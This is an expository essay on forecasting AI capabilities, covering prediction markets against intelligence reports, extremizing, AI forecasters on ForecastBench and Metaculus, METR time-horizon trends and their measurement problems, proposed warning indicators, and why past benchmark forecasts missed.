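Friedman measured quick intuitions, while the Canadian forecasts were finished work, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Still, they show that no correction is safe for everyone. Pushing forecasts towards the extremes improved the Canadian analysts' results but would have made most of Friedman's officials less accurate. AI forecasters could resemble either group, and they may well be cautious about some questions and overconfident about others.

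### A prediction market against written reports

The closest thing to a contest between traditional analysis and combined forecasts took place inside the US intelligence agencies. They ran a prediction market, in which people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so that the price can be read as a probability. Thousands of intelligence staff had accounts, and they traded points instead of money. (Markets in which people play for prestige can be as accurate as real-money markets, according to *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019).)

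Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports and posted them as questions on the prediction market. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so the researchers recruited five experienced analysts to estimate the percentage each forecast implied, though not every analyst read every report. On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcome by 0.302 and the reports' implied probabilities missed it by 0.416.

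The market had later news, because the questions appeared weeks or months after the reports, but this does not seem to explain the whole gap. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for current events, the average miss fell only to 0.394. The market's lead was also smallest on the questions with the longest delays, where newer information should have helped it most.

Mandel, who supports prediction markets in principle, thought the conclusion premature. In *Too soon to tell* (2019), he examined the five readers' own forecasts, made before they opened the reports. Their average Brier score was 0.194 and the market's was 0.188, a difference well within the noise. After reading the reports, they scored 0.150, slightly better than the market. On these questions, a crowd of traders had no clear advantage over a few analysts working alone.

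He also doubted that the readers had measured the reports at all. People who have just forecast an event find it hard to read a long document and state what it implies without being swayed by their own answer. The readers' own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with their readings of the reports, and readers who forecast well made the reports look more accurate than readers who forecast badly did. Traders and report writers also had different tasks, because traders chose their questions, revised their forecasts when they liked and got regular feedback.

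Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered that two forecasts of the same events will correlate anyway. If you guess next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto, your guesses will correlate with a weather site's figures because both are higher in summer. A better test is whether readers' own views matched their own readings more closely than they matched other people's. They did, with an average correlation of 0.43 for their own readings and 0.26 for other people's. The difference between the squares of these correlations is about 0.12, so the readers' opinions accounted for roughly 12 percent of the variation in their readings. Lehner and Stastny added that they had set out to measure the reports as readers understood them, regardless of what the writers meant.

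That seems a fair answer to the charge of bias, but it does not explain why five analysts working alone matched the market. The study is weak evidence for pooling, but better evidence of how badly words can communicate a forecast. For 83 of the questions, two or more analysts read the underlying reports, and on 22 of those the probabilities they inferred differed by 50 percentage points or more. An official is unlikely to interpret an AI forecast full of "could" and "significant" more reliably.

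The study also contains a result in favour of written analysis. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast *away* from what a report implied after reading it, and in 32 of those cases the move made their forecast more accurate. The reports evidently contained useful facts and reasoning that the reports' own forecasts did not fully reflect. Stastny and Lehner suggest using a crowd to estimate what will happen and reports to explain why, which would suit AI policy quite well.

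The often-cited claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30 percent comes from a study of the same intelligence market. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found that the study had no superforecaster-only group. The analysts were beaten by the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm for combining forecasts, which also used ordinary forecasters. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 30 percent margin therefore seems to have come from how the project combined its forecasts.

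### Extremizing

One step in that algorithm was extremizing, which means pushing a pooled forecast further towards 0 or 1. A common formula turns a pooled probability p into

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where a is a number greater than 1. It leaves 50 percent where it is and moves everything else outwards. In terms of odds, it simply raises them to the power a.

Extremizing makes sense because people in a crowd may each know something different. Suppose an event has an even chance, and each of three forecasters has an independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the event is coming. Each should say 67 percent, so their average is 67 percent. Someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds, get 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, and say 89 percent. Extremizing the average with a = 3 gives the same answer. If all three forecasters had read the same report, they would have only one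 piece of evidence between them, and 67 percent would already be right.

Suppose a pooled forecast gives a capability jump a 10 percent chance, and it is extremized with a = 2.5, a value chosen for illustration. The odds fall from 1:9 to 1:243, so the forecast becomes about 0.4 percent. If the jump does not happen, the Brier score improves from 0.01 to almost zero; if it does, the score worsens from 0.81 to 0.99. Extremizing therefore improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is below about 5 percent, halfway between the two forecasts. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, would worsen from 2.3 to 5.5 if the jump occurred.

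The formula also has a problem with rare events, because it treats 50 percent as everyone's starting point. Suppose that jumps of some kind have a base rate of 5 percent, and that each of three forecasters has separate evidence that raises their estimate to 10 percent. Someone with all the evidence would say about 33 percent. The formula instead lowers the forecast to 0.4 percent, because it treats each 10 percent forecast as evidence against the jump because it is below 50 percent. To avoid this, an aggregator would have to measure each forecast against the base rate, and people disagree about the base rate for AI jumps.

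The Canadian forecasts were too cautious in the same way as a crowd's average, though they were not averages themselves, and Mandel and Barnes found that a = 2.2 gave the best calibration. They advised other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. This advice is even more important for AI because, before METR's report of November 2026, outsiders all lacked the same data from inside Anthropic and were mostly extending the same public trends. A hundred of them together would have had little more evidence than ten. Their agreement would have looked like grounds for confidence, and extremizing would have made their shared error larger.

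### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares the two. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning before it produces a final forecast.

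ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from data series such as share prices and takes others from prediction platforms. AI systems had caught up on the data questions by May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events. The institute interpreted this result cautiously. The margins of error overlap a good deal, and a test can fail to find a difference because it has too little data. The institute had also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

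Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament project and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected at once. Its *Not So Fast* argues that continually improving machines are being compared with a fixed human baseline. The superforecasters of 2024 had worked mostly alone and revised little, although teamwork and frequent revision had contributed much to superforecasters' accuracy. The table above supports that point. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objection to the baseline is sound, and only new human forecasts can settle the matter.

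Its other objection matters more for capability jumps. On an earlier round of ForecastBench, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment asks whether today's leading systems are also copying the market, but indirectly. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 cut, staying at 100 percent while the market was in the low 90s. That difference changes the Brier score by less than 0.01, so it is weak evidence that humans forecast better. But a system that mostly repeats the consensus will not provide warning of a jump that the consensus has missed.

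The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by running live contests, and it hides the human forecasts from the bots. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots, most of them from outside developers, forecast on 297 questions, and ten of the platform's professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus pooled the best bots into one team and the professionals into another. The bot team's average score against the professionals was −1.25, where 0 is a tie, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The score had been −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so the gap almost closed in under a year. The bots ran on models such as GPT-5.1, which are now well behind the best.

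Nine of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot. Pooling helped the bots up to a point: the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and adding weaker bots after that made the result worse. The maker of the best open-source bot included the model Grok partly because its forecasts had a low correlation with those of the other models. This is sensible because models trained on much the same public text may well share the same mistakes, and adding more of them would not cancel these out.

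None of this measures how well AI systems forecast AI. Artificial intelligence was one of seventeen topics in the Metaculus contest, and the published comparison combines them all. One of the sample questions asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March, which depends on the company's plans more than on what its models can do. All the questions also closed within a few months. Still, AI forecasters have a large practical advantage because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply and with no drop in effort. This would make it much easier to collect the hundreds of scored forecasts needed to tell a good forecaster of unlikely events from a bad one.

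### Scoring forecasts about AI

Many intelligence analysts dislike scoring. Some quoted by MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, argue that nobody can measure the accuracy of a probability, because an event given a 70 percent chance may not happen even if the forecast was sound. This is less of a problem when several hundred forecasts are scored together. Others say that readers need understanding and options more than accurate predictions, and that an analyst who waits to be confident will warn them too late.

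The worry about late warnings is reasonable if an agency punishes every false alarm. A proper scoring rule does not require that, since an analyst can say 10 percent early and raise it as evidence comes in. But the Brier score gives little reward for accurate probabilities on rare events, so someone who badly underrates them might well remain a superforecaster. An organisation that wanted early warning of AI jumps would have to score those questions separately, probably with a rule that penalises confident misses more than the Brier score does.

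It might also need different people. Superforecasters earned their reputation on politics and economics, and their record on AI includes some bad misses. technicalities and colleagues suggest that expertise could help more in machine learning than in politics, because forecasting a new ability may require understanding how such abilities arise. They would look for competent researchers who enjoy forecasting, though they gave this idea only 40 percent confidence. A commenter on their post who had co-written a white paper on forecasting argued that forecasting platforms are mainly useful for finding experts, which they do more reliably than a PhD does.

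Finding skilled forecasters would require scored questions about AI capabilities, and for practical reasons most of these would have to close within months. A good record of predicting next quarter's benchmark results would be useful, especially for spotting a faster trend. It would be less reliable for identifying who can foresee a new training method, and an outsider with an excellent score still would not know what a company had built but not released.

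## The case for better measurement and warning indicators

The AI Futures Project's change of view in November 2026 is a very strong example for people who think forecasters mostly lack data. A better-trained or better-scored group with the same public charts would probably also have missed what METR found inside Anthropic. On this view, funders should pay for frequent measurements and harder tests, and forecasters should agree in advance on the signs that a jump is coming. Forecasters' errors in predicting results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, partly fit this view.

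### Extending a trend

Many trend forecasts start from time horizons, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to measure one. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve on which the system's chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises:

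ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The values of α and β come from that system's results. The 50 percent horizon is the time at which the left side is zero, so it equals 2^(α/β). With invented values of 3 for α and 0.6 for β, and time measured in minutes, the horizon is 2^5, or 32 minutes. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon of about 6 minutes.

A forecaster plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates, using a logarithmic scale for the horizons, and extends a straight line through the points. In March 2025 the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. A 27-fold rise is 4.75 doublings, and 20 months divided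 by 4.75 gives a doubling time of 4.2 months. Kinniment and colleagues themselves report 3.6 months. Extending each rate to November 2027 gives

27 × 2^(12/4.2) ≈ 196 hours, and

27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 272 hours,

or about five and seven working weeks. The difference looks large, but it has less effect on dates. The faster line reaches four working weeks (160 hours) in late August 2027 and the slower one in mid-October.

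Over a period this short, an error in the starting level matters more than an error in the rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date of any milestone by four or five months.

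Time horizons mostly cover software tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that both measures draw on item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty together. Epoch can include many more benchmarks because, unlike METR, it doesn't tie its scale to how long tasks take humans, but this makes its scores harder to interpret.

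A simplified example shows how merging works. Suppose that the log-odds of a model's score equal its ability minus the test's difficulty. Model A was tested only on an easy test and scored 50 percent. Model B scored 88 percent on the easy test and 27 percent on a hard one. Model C was tested only on the hard test and scored 50 percent. If A's ability and the easy test's difficulty are both set at 0, B has an ability of 2, the hard test has a difficulty of 3, and C has an ability of 3. This puts A and C on one scale although they have no test in common, but their comparison depends entirely on B. If B had scored 50 percent on the hard test because some of the answers were in its training data, the hard test would seem easier and C's estimated ability would fall to 2.

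A forecaster can extend the index as they would a time horizon, by adding next year's expected gain to the best current score. This helps them notice a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025 is visible on the index. But the score alone does not show what a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two models at the top of the index had nearly the same score there but were 17 points apart on this work.

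### Changes in the tests

The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. By May 2026 METR's existing tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It needed harder tasks to report a trustworthy figure of 27 hours.

An earlier revision of METR's task set had a surprisingly large effect on its estimates. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The ratio between them grew from 16 to 59, though neither model had changed. Those were the largest shifts, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of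 difficulty. The human baselines for long tasks were also weak, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new task sets. Each doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). If the tasks of November 2026 stretched the scale by as much again, the rise from 1 to 27 hours would be only a 15-fold rise on the earlier scale, and the doubling time would be 5.1 months instead of 4.2. In that case, a forecaster who simply joined the two points would mistake part of the effect of changing tasks for faster progress.

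METR's published figures suggest a mismatch. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 implies a horizon of 2.7 hours a year earlier. Yet METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5.3 hours on the January tasks. Either the newer tasks give that model a lower horizon, or the latest models fall below the fitted line. Running the same models on both sets of tasks would help show which. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent stretch would take about 31 shared models, given the noise and the spread of scores among the seven.

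### Gaps in the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones, found that the public data could not support the forecast, and audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. To predict ability from training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), a forecaster needs measures of both for the same systems. In the sample, 43 systems have a compute estimate and 26 have a METR time horizon (a measure of ability), but only seven have both.

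Every system with a METR time horizon is closed, meaning that its developer keeps the model's weights private. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. The 35 open-weight systems all have compute estimates but no METR horizons. A forecaster who fitted a line to the seven complete cases would have to guess when applying it to the newest closed models, which are the systems that matter most.

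The sources are also concentrated, with 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73 percent) coming from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that the results are about as diverse as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's tasks favour some kind of model, all 52 results may share the bias.

Costa assembled the sample partly to study compute and ability, so these percentages are not a census of AI testing. METR's share would presumably be lower if the sample included more scores from ordinary benchmarks. But the AI Futures Project's November forecasts also relied mainly on METR, so the evidence used to forecast jumps probably is concentrated there. Costa recommends repeated tests of a fixed panel of open-weight models and overlapping programmes run by several laboratories. Companies' private records may be much fuller, and Costa's conclusions do not cover what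 companies can infer from them.

### Whether growth is exponential

Some critics doubt that AI abilities grow exponentially at all. The simplest alternative is that they improve by a steady amount each year. When METR compared the two shapes in March 2025, an exponential fitted the record much better than a straight line. The following 20 months are a fairer test, because nobody could have chosen a curve to fit them. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the candidates give these horizons for November 2026:

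| Rule | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line through GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's original trend | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 165 days, the trend since 2023 on METR's first set of tasks | 13 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days, the same trend on the January 2026 tasks | 25 hours |
| Reported by Kinniment and colleagues, on newer tasks | up to 27 hours |

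The straight line is too low by a factor of 15, far more than any known effect of changing the tasks. METR's original exponential was also too low, by a factor of nearly four. A forecaster who trusted it would have expected 27 hours only in December 2027. The last two rules did better partly because METR fitted them to models released later in 2025, and the choice between them depended on the set of tasks. The results therefore count against both steady linear growth and an exponential with a fixed seven-month doubling time. In terms of capability jumps, this looks like a faster trend.

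Equal proportional gains in time horizon may also not reflect equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting a task's difficulty vary more freely with the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Someone watching the chart while models crossed this range could have mistaken a small improvement for a large one. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

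Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so people have no sound basis for saying either that AI is improving exponentially or that it has stopped improving. This seems right about ability in general, but a forecast of time horizons needs only human hours, which have equal units. It is harder to say whether those hours correspond to anything a planner cares about.

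In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) says that estimated time horizons, the length of tasks AI systems can complete at a given success rate, mostly don't match the data OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, horizons converted from scores on Epoch's index were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best systems on September 1, 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations had predicted.

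Part of this gap comes from the conversion. In November the best horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models was 27 hours at 50 percent success, so the horizon at 80 percent must have been shorter. The 26.7 hours that Naam criticises was apparently too high even for METR's tasks. Naam also addresses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible, which would lower their horizons. But these problems seem unlikely to explain a factor of 133. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most work has neither feature.

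METR has started to test less tidy work, including a task in which models had to design evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast of 196 or 272 hours should therefore specify the kind of work it covers. Otherwise, an official could badly misread 196 hours as "five weeks of a researcher's job".

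### Forecasts as scenarios

Some planners would rather not depend on a date that varies so much with the choice of tests. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want governments to treat early artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a scenario plausible and serious enough to need a plan, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of their report for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under the researchers' direction.

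They rate the growth of computing power and investment as robust signals of where AI is heading, and specific dates as weak ones. The ratings are based on how consistent and independent the signals are, since nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself. They also doubt that existing benchmarks can track progress for long. For example, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023. Later models all scored near the top, where even a large gain in ability would barely change the score.

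Forecasts treated as scenarios still need probabilities. A government with a limited budget would reasonably prepare more for a 30 percent chance of AGI in 2027 than for a 2 percent chance. Sarma and colleagues do not want to abolish the numbers, and they ask for forecasts that show how a decision would change the outcome, such as how a different investment policy would shift timelines. They also concede that if the shortest timelines are right, many of the institutions they recommend would not be ready in time.

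RAND's most practical proposal is to set triggers, which are observable events that would make officials revisit their plans. Two examples are AI that can complete multiweek software projects on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. If "multiweek" means 80 hours at 50 percent success, AI would reach the first trigger in May or June 2027 at either METR's current rate or the slower 4.2-month rate. But RAND specifies neither a success rate nor who would measure it, so two officials could disagree about whether the same model had met the condition. The automation trigger is even vaguer, because measuring AI research by hours, tasks or spending can give different percentages.

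### Writing indicators with thresholds

In the technique that intelligence agencies call indicators and warning, analysts start from the event they fear and work backwards to what would have to happen first. An army about to invade, for instance, usually has to move fuel and set up field hospitals. Analysts also decide beforehand what level of each sign would count as a warning, because someone who already doubts that an invasion is coming can find an innocent explanation for each sign as it appears.

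A good indicator is common before the event and rare otherwise. As an invented example, suppose that a capability jump has a 10 percent chance of happening next year, and that a sign comes before 60 percent of jumps but also appears in 15 percent of years without one. If the sign appears, the chance of a jump rises to 31 percent; if not, it falls to 5 percent. About two in three alarms would be false. That error rate is tolerable if the response is to rerun some tests and convene a meeting, but not if it is to shut down a data centre.

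Two indicators for AI, written with the figures available in late 2026, might look like this:

- **Public time horizon:** An independent tester finds that a public model's 50 percent horizon is at least twice what METR's 3.6-month trend gives for its release date, after running at least five older models on the same tasks. For a model released in late May 2027 the trend gives 86 hours, so the threshold is 171 hours. Forecasters publish revised estimates within two weeks.
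- **Pace inside a company:** Over six months, a company's best internal models gain points on Epoch's index at least 1.5 times as fast as its models did between March 2024 and October 2025, and faster growth in training compute does not explain the difference. The company tells an outside evaluator and the government within two weeks.

The public indicator uses a factor of two to allow for noise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, so its lower end was about half the estimate. With a similar interval, a model would have to be at about twice the trend for its whole interval to lie above the trend line. The drawback is that a model could be three months ahead of the trend without triggering the indicator. Rerunning older models guards against mistaking a change in the tasks for a jump in capability.

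The company indicator uses a lower threshold than the factor of two in Anthropic's safety policy because it is meant to give earlier warning. The lower threshold would also produce more false alarms, because such estimates are so uncertain. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic has already passed 1.5, so this version would be more useful for its competitors. The company indicator could reveal a faster trend before the company released the models concerned, whereas the public indicator could at best identify a jump soon after a release.

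### Signs that only insiders see

An indicator can't warn outsiders if only a company's staff can see it. Anthropic's policy already contained a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and in early November 2026 the company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. Later that week, Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. Outsiders therefore had little or no advance notice that the company was reaching an early-warning threshold.

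METR's access to Anthropic provided some help. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether a finding depended significantly on redacted information. But because of Anthropic's redactions, an official could receive a warning without being able to check it, a familiar problem with secret foreign weapons programmes.

Public testing leaves much the same gap. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and a measurement usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR also skips some models, and at one point in 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the last new model was added to the original chart in May 2026. Kinniment and colleagues published their update in November, so the chart gained no new models for about six months while Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

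Sarma and colleagues accept that the companies are best placed to track how much of their research AI is doing. They expect a company to hesitate to share these figures if others don't, because of its competitors and how regulators might react. They suggest common reporting formats, backed by voluntary commitments or an agreement that the government helps to arrange. Naam cites OpenAI's published data as the standard that Anthropic and others should meet. But a company that publishes voluntarily can stop when the figures become awkward. A duty to notify an outside body when an indicator passes its threshold would be harder to abandon, though that body would still need enough access to check the company's measurements.

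## Why past AI capability forecasts missed

Forecasters have published numerical predictions of AI test scores for several years, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to show where the predictions went wrong. Most of those that missed were too low, though some well-known ones were too high. Many forecasters also wrote down their reasons, which helps to distinguish faulty reasoning from bad luck.

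### Competition mathematics

In 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU is the broad test of knowledge, and the other two test computer vision. These were the results for the first year:

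| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected AI to pass 50 percent only in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly fast.

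Google published the record MATH score, set by its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the best score on the closing date would have been about 7 percent, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. But the timing can't explain the next year's error. The original forecast for June 2023 was 21 percent, and the best system scored 69.6 percent.

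Weak incentives and software limits don't explain much of the miss either. The prizes came to only about $20 per person for each forecast, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could give. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, around $2,500 for a forecast without those limits. AI's score in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

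The forecasters had very little evidence. The first MATH scores came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and nobody had yet got a model to write out its reasoning on the test. The forecasters might have been more accurate if they had checked how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7 percent to 49 percent within a year.

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and they were good. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again. Their median was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give about 74. GPT-4 then scored 86. One experienced forecaster did not forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's result for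 months.

### Olympiad gold

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they forecast and then debated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to come due, out of 172. Four concerned AI benchmarks, and these are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

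| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If a capability jump is an outcome that forecasters gave less than a 20 percent chance, Olympiad gold was a jump for both groups, but the MATH and MMLU scores were jumps only for the superforecasters.

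Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the four outcomes a joint probability about 65 times higher for the experts than for the superforecasters. That overstates the difference, because better language models drove all four results, which makes them closer to one or two pieces of evidence than four. The experts were still clearly less wrong about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

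Some of the superforecasters' error came from outdated information. In the first round, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55 percent, at about the time Minerva reached 50 percent. Many had apparently not heard of Minerva, and they raised their forecasts in the later round, when more of them knew about it.

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules: assume nothing changes, or extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. We can therefore learn little from the rules' success about how to forecast a jump. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

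The participants who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in two other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Assuming faster progress in every technology to correct for the AI misses would have made these forecasts less accurate.

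### A good year for benchmark forecasts

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and they expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

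| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
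| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This record is much better than the one from 2022. The forecasters also had a fair idea of how uncertain they were. Depending on the benchmark, 70 to 87 percent of their 80 percent ranges contained the outcome, though only 58 percent did for revenue.

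Some forecasters who gave reasons for their Cybench predictions said the test looked hard, and they did not extend its existing trend. Others reasonably but wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was too low for two reasons. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated starting figure therefore accounts for nearly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8 times.

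Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that companies optimise their models for this test and that scores usually rise quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and suspects that the forecasts missed partly by chance.

The nearly perfect median forecast on FrontierMath was also partly luck. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. People who forecast before the announcement were about 30 percent too low, and people who forecast after it were about 10 percent too high. The later group had also started from a high figure, because o3 scored only about 19 percent on Epoch AI's own test, the kind used to resolve the forecasting question.

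Forecasters did worse on biological risk. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. A high rating required that a model either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give useful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents doubted the first, apparently correctly, but underestimated the chance of the second. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help, so the error was not limited to AI Digest's readers.

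### Forecasts that AI overtook within months

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, it asked them to predict the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

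This miss is a little less serious than it looks. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the test then had 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The 95 percent confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from about 12 to 62 percent, so the result alone cannot rule out a true success rate of 14 percent. But the question was about the highest score, and the experts should probably have allowed for the fact that, when many models are tested on so few problems, at least one is likely to score above its true success rate by chance.

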